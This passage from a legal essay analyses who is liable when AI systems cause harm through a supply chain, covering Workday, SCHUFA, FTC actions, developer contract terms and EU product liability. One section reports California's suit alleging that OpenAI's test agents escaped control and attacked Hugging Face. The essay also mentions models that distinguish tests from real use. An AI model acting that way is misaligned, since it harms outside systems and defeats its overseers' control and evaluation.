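Nippon alleges a concrete loss, saying it had to pay lawyers to respond to Dela Torre's filings. By contrast, in *MillerKing v. DoNotPay* (2023), another federal court in Illinois dismissed a law firm's claim that an online "robot lawyer" was practising illegally, because the firm could not show that the service had harmed it. If Nippon's claim about unlicensed practice fails, its claim for abuse of process could still continue, since that claim does not require the court to decide whether a chatbot can practise law, as National Law Review notes.

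Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is really about product liability, because OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT could pass the bar exam but did not design it to handle legal problems safely. Product liability describes the alleged wrong better than a licensing law does. But it may not help Nippon recover its legal fees, because they are a purely financial loss, like the rejected applicant's wages.

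A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI in California, alleging that bad medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, as reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. No doctor was involved in that exchange. In the clinic case, a licensed doctor signed off on the final decision, which exposes the doctor to discipline but could also help the developer defend itself against a charge of unlicensed practice.

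Some legislatures are writing rules specifically for AI companies. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, lets the state's health licensing boards act against companies that develop or deploy AI that falsely implies its advice comes from a licensed professional. An Illinois law of August 2025 goes further for mental health, forbidding companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. New York legislators were considering a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

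These laws give licensing authorities some power over companies that have no licence. But a company breaks none of them if it presents its dosing assistant as software and leaves the decision to a doctor. Authorities also cannot use them against the tool supplier or the labelling firm, since neither gives the patient advice that a regulator could call the practice of medicine.

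## Treating the vendor as an agent, a decision-maker or a source of deception

Product liability, the AI Act and professional discipline all leave the rejected applicant without compensation. But the applicant could also argue that the vendor took over part of the employer's job, produced a score that decided the application or made false claims about its software. None of these arguments depends on whether the software is a defective product.

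### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through Workday, whose software collects and screens applications for employers, and that every employer rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination in a federal court in California.

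American laws forbid discrimination by employers and employment agencies but do not mention software vendors. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint against Workday in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. According to the employment law blog Law and the Workplace (2024), he then added the theories that Workday was the employers' agent or an indirect employer. The law firm Seyfarth noted that the federal agency that enforces these laws filed a brief supporting him.

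Judge Rita Lin ruled on the new complaint that July, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024):

| Theory or claim | Ruling | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workday is an employment agency | Dismissed | It screened applicants but did not find them for employers |
| Workday is the employers' agent | Allowed | Employers had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting people |
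| Workday is an indirect employer | Not decided | The agency theory was enough |
| Workday discriminated on purpose | Dismissed | Knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them |
| Workday aided and abetted discrimination under California law | Dismissed, with permission to amend | Mobley had not identified an employer that discriminated, or shown that Workday knew of it |

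The agency theory succeeded because the federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Appeal courts elsewhere had held that an outside firm can be liable in its own right if an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as hiring or firing. Lin found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated such a function to Workday. The company's website advertised that its software could automatically move candidates forward or dispose of their applications, and Mobley had received rejections in the middle of the night, which suggested that no human had read his applications.

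Judge Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a human agent. In an earlier case, an appeal court had held a benefits administrator liable as the employer's agent for using mortality tables that gave men larger pensions than women. Lin reasoned that, if Workday's argument were right, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

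At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the employer did not know and the vendor could not be liable, nobody would be. Lin thought Congress had included agents in the definition of "employer" to prevent that.

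But she did not treat every software company as an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet, discards everyone over 40 and emails the rejections, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider has taken part in the decision.

The surviving claims allege *disparate impact*, meaning that a hiring practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Mobley must identify the practice, show a significant disparity and prove that the practice caused it. He does not have to prove what Workday's engineers intended, which would be hard for any outsider.

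The ruling is a limited precedent. As in *Garcia*, the judge had to assume that the claimant's allegations were true. Workday also waited until the hearing to argue that the statutes make employers liable for their agents without making the agents liable too. Lin held that the argument came too late and explained why she would have rejected it anyway, but an appeal court might disagree with her.

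### From one applicant to 15,000

Suing the vendor instead of the employers also gave Mobley better evidence. One rejection by one employer proves almost nothing. But because his applications all went through Workday, Lin treated his rejections by many employers as if a single employer had rejected a hundred similar people. A hidden supplier can therefore be easier to build a case against than any of its customers.

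In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley invite others to join his age discrimination claim in a *collective action*, a lawsuit that covers only people who choose to take part. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the group as people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened these people's applications, did not recommend them, and then either told the employer or rejected them automatically. The group excludes people whom the software filtered out using only the employer's own criteria, because Workday was then acting only as a tool, like a spreadsheet.

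Members can seek an injunction if they could not compete on equal terms and intend to apply through Workday again. They do not have to show that they would have got the job. Damages may be harder to obtain, since an applicant's qualifications could then matter.

Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. But the standard at this stage was low, and the only direct consequence was that applicants would receive a notice.

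The case grew again on 22 June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law by people outside the state who had applied for jobs outside it, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its Californian headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software treats signs of illness or disability, such as employment gaps, as reasons to reject applicants. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

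More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse to certify wider classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation. Workday also says applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that comparison is sound, it is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because they have to show that the AI made a difference. Lin, who has not found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

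### Agency in the hiring case

If the hiring case happened in the United States, the vendor could plausibly count as the employer's agent, because an employer that sends out rejections without reading them has delegated the decision.

The applicant would also need to connect the error to a protected trait. The labelling workers marked career breaks as poor performance, which could disadvantage women who had left work to raise children, or people who had been ill. A model that misreads foreign degree titles could disadvantage people from other countries. But if the licence-checking tool lists a valid licence as expired because of a random clerical error, the applicant has no claim under discrimination law, even though they lose the same income.

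The model developer is harder to treat as an agent than the vendor is. The employer has delegated nothing to the developer and may not know its name, while the developer may not know that the vendor screens job applications. Agency normally requires both sides to agree that one will act for the other. An agent can appoint a subagent to do part of the work, but buying access to a model on standard terms doesn't look much like such an appointment.

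The applicant's best reply is that Lin focused on the function rather than how anyone performed it. If the vendor sends the whole application to the model and passes on whatever score comes back, the model performs the function that made Workday a possible agent. A model that only extracts degree titles for the vendor's own scoring program is closer to the spreadsheet. The applicant's argument would be strongest against a developer that markets its model for ranking candidates.

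Workday told the court that one disputed feature only connects employers to AI tools from other companies. If so, Lin's reasoning would seem to make those companies the more natural defendants. Workday also points out that two companies built the three features now in dispute and trained them on different data. It uses this to argue against hearing everyone's claims in a single case, so a long supply chain can help a vendor even when the vendor is easy to identify.

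The labelling firm is out of reach, because it never took part in a decision about any applicant.

### When producing a score is a decision

In the EU, the applicant could turn to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

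SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and gives the scores to lenders. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union case usually known as the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions.

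The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. A person subject to an automated decision may demand meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide that information, and the lender could not, because SCHUFA had never told it how the score worked.

The Court of Justice agreed. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes it as seeing "a risk of circumventing Article 22" if the score were treated as only a preparatory act. The law firm Matheson notes that the score would then also have escaped the article's other safeguards, including the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision.

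The Court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contractual relationship with the person. In this case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court left the German court to decide whether the score had determined the refusal at issue and whether German law validly permitted the scoring, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains.

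SCHUFA's trade secrecy claim would be weaker today. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims a trade secret must let an authority or court weigh it against the person's right to know.

### The applicant's rights against a vendor and a tool supplier

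The SCHUFA ruling is most useful to an applicant when a recruiter glances at each file and then follows the score. The employer could claim a human made the decision, and the vendor could claim it only gave advice. The vendor's argument fails if recruiters nearly always follow the score, but it may succeed if they rely heavily on other factors, as the law firm Bristows points out. The vendor's legal position therefore depends partly on how its customers use the score, which it may be unable to see.

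The vendor has another defence, because Article 22 places its duties on the *controller*, the company that decides why and how to use personal data. SCHUFA ran its own scoring business, but a hiring vendor might process applications only on the employer's instructions, which would make it a *processor* with fewer duties. The applicant would have to show that the vendor made important choices of its own, such as what the score measures and which past applications the system is trained on.

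If the applicant succeeds, Article 82 of the GDPR lets them claim compensation for financial loss caused by the breach, which the AI Act does not. The applicant would still have to prove that they would have got the job through a lawful process, and a court might be reluctant to assume that.

The developer is again harder to reach. The Court's test concerns the company that draws on a score when dealing with the person, which is the employer. The vendor may rely completely on the model's output, but it has no relationship with the applicant to begin or end. The developer would probably also be a processor working for the vendor or the employer. A court worried about gaps might still reach the developer if the model produced the final score and the vendor could not explain it, though it could more easily order the vendor to obtain the explanation.

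The licence-checking tool is different, because its supplier keeps records about named people. If the supplier decides what to keep and why, it is itself a controller, and Article 5 of the GDPR requires it to take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate. The applicant could demand a correction and perhaps claim compensation, without showing that the tool made a decision or that anyone discriminated. An inaccurate record may therefore be the easiest error to pursue under the GDPR, although American discrimination law handles it worst.

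### Supplying the means to deceive

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its *means and instrumentalities* theory, these include giving someone else the means to deceive consumers. An early example is *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a manufacturer sold underwear with labels suggesting it was wool, although some of it was as little as 10% wool. The shopkeepers knew this, but the labels misled their customers. The Supreme Court let the FTC act against the manufacturer, which had never dealt with those customers.

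In September 2024 the FTC used the theory against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating customer reviews. A user could type a few words and receive a review full of specific details the user had not supplied. Some subscribers produced thousands of reviews. The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to mislead shoppers. Rytr settled, paid nothing and agreed to stop offering the feature.

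Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that the FTC had not identified any false review that a customer had posted, and that a tool is not illegal just because somebody could misuse it. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became chair, and in December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

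The FTC can still use the theory, because it withdrew only the Rytr order and no court ruled on the question. The objection to the Rytr case was fair, since many ordinary tools can produce a false review. Winsted wrote the misleading labels itself, whereas Rytr's customers decided whether to publish what the software generated.

In the hiring case, the system can wrongly reject the applicant without anyone deceiving them. The theory would apply if the vendor gave employers a false statement to show applicants, such as a claim that independent experts had tested the system for bias. It could also apply to the developer if the developer had invented those test results and supplied them for that purpose. The developer would not be liable under this theory just for selling a model that a vendor might describe dishonestly, at least on the FTC's present view. The applicant could not bring such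 a case, because only the government can enforce the FTC Act.

### A vendor's promises to its own customers

A vendor may also mislead the deployer. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that used AI to summarise patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, implying that the software almost never made a serious false statement. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals.

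The two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises, or to have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows or should know of.

The attorney general did not need to find an injured patient or trace an error through the software. This approach could protect people before anything goes wrong, because a hospital that knows the true error rate can decide how carefully its staff should check the summaries. In the hiring case, a state could act against a vendor that advertised near-perfect accuracy without testing its system on foreign degrees. This would not compensate the applicant for lost wages, but the vendor's explanation of its figures might be useful evidence in a discrimination claim.

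Deception law can reach a developer behind the vendor more easily than agency law can when the developer has made a false claim. If the vendor copied its claimed error rate from the developer's advertising, a state could investigate the developer for making the original claim without deciding whether the model was a component or whether the employer had delegated anything to the developer.

This approach is weak because a company can avoid much of the risk by promising very little. A developer that publishes no accuracy figures is harder to accuse of deception than one that publishes results from a flawed test, though hiding a serious known problem can also be deceptive. The labelling firm probably makes no public claims.

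### California's case and the FTC's inquiries

The most prominent public actions of 2026 concern harm that developers allegedly caused directly. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days in July. OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight. But by its own account, it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

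There was no separate deployer between OpenAI and Hugging Face, because OpenAI built the models, ran the tests and was responsible for the environment from which the agents escaped. California therefore does not need to show that OpenAI acted as anyone's agent or supplied a defective part. It relies on its unfair competition law, which covers misleading business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with rights the public shares.

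Even a state can struggle to find out what happened inside an AI developer. California's attorney general announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California is seeking penalties and an order to remove the danger, so Hugging Face would have to claim its own losses separately.

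A developer might be liable for public nuisance even when other companies stand between it and the people harmed. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held former lead paint manufacturers responsible for dangers in older homes. The companies had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was harmful, though they had not sold it to the current residents. A developer that promoted its model for hiring while knowing it misread foreign degrees would have done something similar. But an applicant's loss of a job is private, and a court may doubt that a series of wrongful rejections interferes with a right belonging to the whole public.

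The FTC is also investigating developers for possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The agency reportedly requested information about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena demands evidence and is not a finding that a company broke the law. In the known cases where the two companies' models broke into outside systems during testing, there was again no deployer between the developer and those systems. If the FTC instead examines what the companies told businesses that build on their models, its inquiries could come closer to the applicant's problem.

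## Passing the loss back up the chain by contract

A patient who can claim the whole award from the vendor can leave it to the vendor to recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault. The vendor's contract with a supplier may contain an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the other side's losses from a particular kind of claim. It may also contain a *warranty disclaimer*, a refusal to promise that the product is accurate or suits the customer's purpose, and a *liability cap*, the most that one side can owe the other. Apart from the contract, national law often gives the vendor a right of *contribution*, which lets someone who has paid more than their share of a joint debt recover the excess from others who were also liable.

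### What model developers promise their customers

Large developers indemnify their business customers, but mostly against copyright and other intellectual property claims. None of the promises described here covers a claim by a patient who receives the wrong dose. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* protect a customer against claims that its paid use of Anthropic's models, or the resulting output, infringes someone's intellectual property rights. OpenAI made a similar promise in its services agreement of May 2025, and its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, extend that promise to output. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires users of its Azure OpenAI service to have certain safeguards in place to be protected.

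Even the copyright promise may be of limited use to a system vendor, whose business is combining the model with other companies' technology. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude claims to the extent that they arise from such combinations.

The other terms are less generous:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promise about quality | None; the service comes "as is" | The service will broadly match its documentation, but output may be inaccurate |
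| Losses excluded | Indirect and consequential losses | The same, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
| Cap on liability | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Does the cap limit indemnities? | No | No |
| Claims the customer must cover | Those related to its inputs and data, or to forbidden uses | Those related to its own application or content, or to forbidden uses |

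A version of OpenAI's agreement dated 1 January 2026 keeps the 12-month cap and the intellectual property indemnity, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such contracts.

To recover the patient's award under terms like these, the dosing vendor would first have to show that the developer broke a promise, which is difficult if the developer never promised accuracy. OpenAI's current terms also exclude diagnosing or treating patients from the intended uses of its services, although the same document covers ChatGPT for Healthcare. If the vendor can show a broken promise, the developer can still argue that money paid to a patient is an indirect loss. The cap matters only if the vendor wins both arguments.

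The customer indemnities in the last row of the table can pass the loss down the chain instead of up. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, if a patient sued OpenAI over an assistant that a customer had built on its model, OpenAI could ask the customer to pay its legal costs and any award. The indemnity that customers give Anthropic is narrower, though a claim about a wrong dose might still "relate to" the details the doctor typed in. It also does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law, and lawyers could dispute whether supplying a defective model is a violation. Some tool suppliers accept a similar risk. Mistral AI's *Connectors terms* require a firm that builds a connector between Mistral's products and an outside service to indemnify Mistral.

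Anthropic's European customers contract with its Irish subsidiary under Irish law, so they have an EU company to pursue, but a single arbitrator in Dublin decides their disputes. A vendor might therefore lose to the patient in court because the model was defective, then have to prove the defect again to an arbitrator who never heard the patient's evidence. If the vendor can recover at most €60,000, the claim may not be worth the legal fees.

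### Recourse under the Product Liability Directive

Article 14 of the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets a firm that has compensated the injured person pursue other firms liable for the same damage. The directive leaves the division of the loss to national law. Under Germany's existing product liability statute, for example, the division depends mainly on how far each firm caused the damage.

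Article 14 applies only between firms that are liable under the Directive. The vendor can use it against the developer if a defect in the model made the assistant defective, but probably not against the labelling firm. A clinic that has compensated the patient for its doctor's carelessness cannot use it, because the Directive does not normally make a clinic liable. The clinic would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on national rules on contribution.

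The vendor may also find its case harder to prove than the patient did. The Directive gives its disclosure rights and presumptions to a person claiming compensation for damage from a defective product, which arguably excludes a firm seeking recourse. But Article 5 also allows claims by anyone who has taken over the injured person's rights (*subrogation*). In some countries, including Germany, a joint debtor who pays the creditor takes over the creditor's claim against the others, up to the amount they owe that debtor. A vendor there could argue that it takes over the patient's presumptions too.

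Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer has no right of recourse against the maker of a defective software component if the manufacturer waived that right by contract and the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market. EU law defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. These figures include related companies, so a start-up that belongs to a large group does not qualify. A small firm that later grows keeps its protection for components it has already released.

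According to the recitals, the manufacturer of the finished product is liable for its components in any event, so such a waiver does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. That liability helps the patient only if the manufacturer can pay.

The provision refers only to software components. The interaction tool should qualify, because it is a program that checks prescriptions. If the supplier instead sent the vendor a monthly list of dangerous drug combinations, the list might not count as software, and the waiver's effect would then depend on national contract law.

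The Directive does not mention waivers in favour of *large* suppliers. A vendor could argue that the protection for small firms is an exception, so a large developer cannot get much the same result with a low cap. The developer could reply that Article 14 leaves recourse to national law, and that the drafters wrote a rule against limiting liability where they wanted one, as they did for claims by the injured person. The developer's reading seems more natural, but no court has considered the question, and the answer could be worth a lot of money to a small vendor.

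### The clinic case in figures

In an invented example, a court awards the patient €400,000 and finds both the model and the interaction tool defective. National law assigns half the loss (€200,000) to the developer and a quarter (€100,000) each to the vendor and the tool supplier. The vendor paid the developer €60,000 in fees over the past year, and their contract caps the developer's liability at that amount. The tool supplier is a small firm, and the vendor has waived recourse against it.

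Without the cap and the waiver, a vendor that paid the patient would recover €300,000 and bear only its own share. With them, it recovers at most €60,000 and bears €340,000. If the vendor has only €100,000, the result depends on whom the patient sues:

| Who bears the loss | Vendor can pay in full | Vendor has €100,000 and the patient sues only the vendor | Vendor has €100,000 and the patient also sues the developer |
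| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient | €0 | €300,000 | €0 |
| Vendor | €340,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Developer | €60,000 | €0 | €300,000 |
| Tool supplier | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The first column assumes the vendor gets the full €60,000 from the developer. The second assumes the vendor has no other creditors, so a real patient might receive less than €100,000. Since the vendor has paid no more than its own share, it probably has no contribution claim against anyone. The bankrupt vendor's administrator could still try to claim €60,000 from the developer for breach of contract, but all the vendor's creditors would normally share that money.

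In the third column, the patient collects the missing €300,000 from the developer. The cap does not prevent this, because a contract cannot limit a company's liability towards the injured person. The patient could also demand the whole €400,000 from the developer, or from the tool supplier, whose waiver protects it only against claims by the vendor.

The third column also leaves out the developer's possible recourse. The developer has paid €100,000 more than its share and could seek that sum from the tool supplier, because Article 12(2) removes only the recourse of the manufacturer that integrated the software, and the developer never agreed to a waiver. A small supplier could therefore negotiate a waiver with its customer and still lose €100,000 if that customer goes bankrupt.

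An indemnity like OpenAI's would change the result again. Suppose the vendor can pay, but the patient sues only the developer and collects €400,000. The developer demands the full amount from the vendor, which bears all of it because the cap does not limit indemnities. National law might not let a developer pass on the cost of its own defective model. German courts, for example, review standard terms even in contracts between businesses, but a contract under another country's law may not be subject to that review.

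National law also determines how long a firm has to seek recourse, who bears a bankrupt firm's share and whether a contractual cap limits a claim for contribution. Anthropic has tried to settle the last point by applying its cap to negligence and strict product liability as well as to breach of contract.

The cap does not bind the patient's health insurer either. An insurer that has paid for the patient's hospital treatment may take over that part of the claim and sue the developer directly. It has more money for a lawsuit than the patient and can wait longer for the outcome, and it may see similar injuries at several clinics.

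If the faulty kidney labels were the only cause, the patient would have no claim against the developer or the tool supplier. If the vendor had only €100,000, €300,000 of the loss would go unpaid unless the country had a compensation scheme or the patient could prove that the clinic was negligent. Under the Directive, such a scheme should preferably not use public money.

### Whether contracts make direct claims unnecessary

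As the first column of the table suggests, the patient may not need to sue a supplier. The patient can sue the firm that is easiest to find, and the firms can settle among themselves who should have prevented the error. They understand the technology better than the patient does and may divide the risk more sensibly than a court would. This works only if the vendor can bargain with its suppliers, each firm can pay what it owes, and somebody can find out whose fault it was.

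The vendor in the example spends only €5,000 a month with the developer, so it is unlikely to negotiate any changes to the contract. Customers can accept the standard terms online, and Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice. A large hospital group could probably get better terms from the vendor, including a full indemnity, but if the vendor has only €100,000, the indemnity is worth at most that much.

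A developer can defend its liability cap as part of the price. It may not know which of its many customers calculate doses and which write advertisements. If it covered every loss, the advertising firms would pay higher fees to insure the dosing vendors. That is a fair reason not to offer everyone unlimited cover. But a cap based on fees depends on how much a customer uses the model, and a dosing assistant that sends a few short requests a day can do far more damage than an advertising firm that generates thousands of pages.

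The price argument also assumes that the vendor will have to bear the losses that the developer does not. But a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause can't lose more than it has, so it has too little reason to prevent that harm, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose the dosing assistant has a 1% chance of causing the €400,000 injury, so the expected harm is €4,000. Testing the assistant on kidney patients would cost €2,500 and remove the risk. The test is worth doing, but a vendor with only €100,000 to lose has an expected loss of just €1,000 without it. If the vendor thinks only about money, it will skip the test and prefer a cheap model with a low liability cap to a more expensive one with a high cap. Both firms can be content with that contract because the patient, who has no say in it, bears most of the risk.

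Direct liability gives the developer a reason to care about the other €300,000. The developer could correct the confusion over units or refuse to supply uninsured dosing vendors. But direct liability helps only when the patient can prove that the model was defective, so it would not make anyone check the labels.

Even firms that have a contract with each other still find it hard to establish who was at fault. The vendor can keep its own record of what the model returned, but it needs the developer's test results to show that the developer knew about the problem. The written agreement that the AI Act requires might give the vendor access to those results, if the vendor negotiated for that before the injury.

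Contracts work better for smaller losses. Suppose the employer in the hiring case pays the rejected applicant €30,000 under discrimination law and recovers it from the vendor, which can show that the developer broke a promise about the model. If the developer's liability is capped at €60,000, the vendor could recover the full amount. But the cap appears to cover all the vendor's claims together, so if the same fault led to 20 such payments, the vendor would owe €600,000 and could recover only €60,000 from the developer.

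### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance could solve much of the solvency problem. If the vendor had €400,000 of cover, the patient would receive the full award even though the vendor could not pay it. An insurer could also charge less to a vendor that tests its assistant on kidney patients, which would give the vendor a reason to run the test. The clinic could refuse to buy from an uninsured vendor.

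The vendor may not buy enough insurance voluntarily. In the example, full cover would cost at least the €4,000 of expected harm plus the insurer's expenses, while an uninsured vendor expects to lose only €1,000. Shavell found that a firm unable to pay for all the harm it might cause also has less reason to insure, because it has little to lose.

Insurance also leaves the developer's cap in place. An insurer that pays the patient on the vendor's behalf takes over the vendor's rights against the developer, so it could normally recover no more than €60,000. The vendor's premium would therefore have to cover risks that the developer created and is better able to reduce.

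Some insurers have sought to exclude these risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's proposed exclusion was especially broad and applied to claims from any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, including one for product liability cover. An insurer that adds this exclusion to a policy could refuse to pay for an overdose caused by a language model, even if the policy would have covered the same mistake in ordinary software.

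These forms are American, and their existence does not show how many policies contain them, so the vendor in the clinic case may still find cover in Europe. But insurers there have the same main worry, that many customers will claim at once. They can usually pay for one large accident because most of their other customers do not have one on the same day. If a developer releases an update that confuses micrograms with milligrams, every vendor using that model could face claims at the same time.

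Other insurers do sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re has covered poor AI performance since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs badly. An insurer can test one type of system before setting a price, but testing every possible use of a general-purpose model is harder. A policy that pays the vendor for its own lost revenue would not help the patient, so the vendor needs cover for injuries to other people.

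The Directive does not require any firm to buy such cover. By 9 December 2030, the European Commission must report on how the Directive is working and include information on whether product liability insurance is available.

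## Whether liability should extend further upstream

A liability cap or an insolvent vendor can leave the cost of a developer's mistake with a small firm or with the patient. Many proposals to change this rest on an economic argument from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do so is to make the *cheapest cost avoider* pay, meaning whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

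In a hypothetical example, 200 vendors build products on a model that confuses micrograms with milligrams. Each vendor could add a unit check for €3,000, for a total of €600,000. Retraining the model to stop making the mistake would cost the developer €100,000. If only the vendors are liable, the developer has little financial reason to retrain it, and the same protection costs six times as much.

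The vendors could instead pay the developer €500 each to correct the model. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if such bargains cost nothing to make, the parties would reach the efficient result whoever was liable. But the vendors may not know one another, and each would rather let the others pay. Making the developer liable avoids the need for a bargain.

### Testing the argument

The developer can prevent only some harms more cheaply than anyone else. It can correct the unit error once for every customer, and it can pass on its test results for almost nothing. But it would have to study the dosing assistant closely to know that someone should test it on kidney patients, whereas the vendor could run that test for €2,500. The labelling firm, or the vendor that wrote its instructions, could probably have corrected the kidney labels most cheaply. The cheapest-avoider argument therefore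 supports making developers pay for particular faults, not for everything that goes wrong in a product containing their model.

Sometimes both firms should act. If retraining removed 90% of the unit errors, the dosing vendor's check could still be worth €3,000, because one remaining error might kill a patient. A rule that put the whole loss on the developer would give the vendor no financial reason to add the check.

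The argument also assumes that liability will make developers more careful. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But a supplier can also respond by leaving the market. DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, a small company that put a few cents' worth into each of its jaw implants. The implants broke down, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent millions of dollars on them, and in the early 1990s it stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of implant materials from most such claims.

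A model developer has more reason than DuPont had to keep selling to medical customers, since it may earn a lot from them and can improve what it sells them. But a developer that cannot tell a dosing vendor from an advertising firm might forbid medical uses, which would not help patients if vendors ignored the ban.

The Product Liability Directive makes the developer of a defective model liable, but only for losses like the patient's, so the claim that present rules miss the developer is only partly true. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the United States has few precedents on who pays for harm caused by AI agents or how careful developers must be.

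### Objections and replies

A developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model and may not know everything the model can do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. It seems unfair to blame a developer for a danger that no reasonable test would have found.

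*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* answers by comparing the developer to the maker of a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker chooses the sides and how likely each is to come up, though not how any throw will land. On this view, it is enough that the developer should have foreseen that a model handling measurements would sometimes get the units wrong, even if it did not foresee this patient's overdose.

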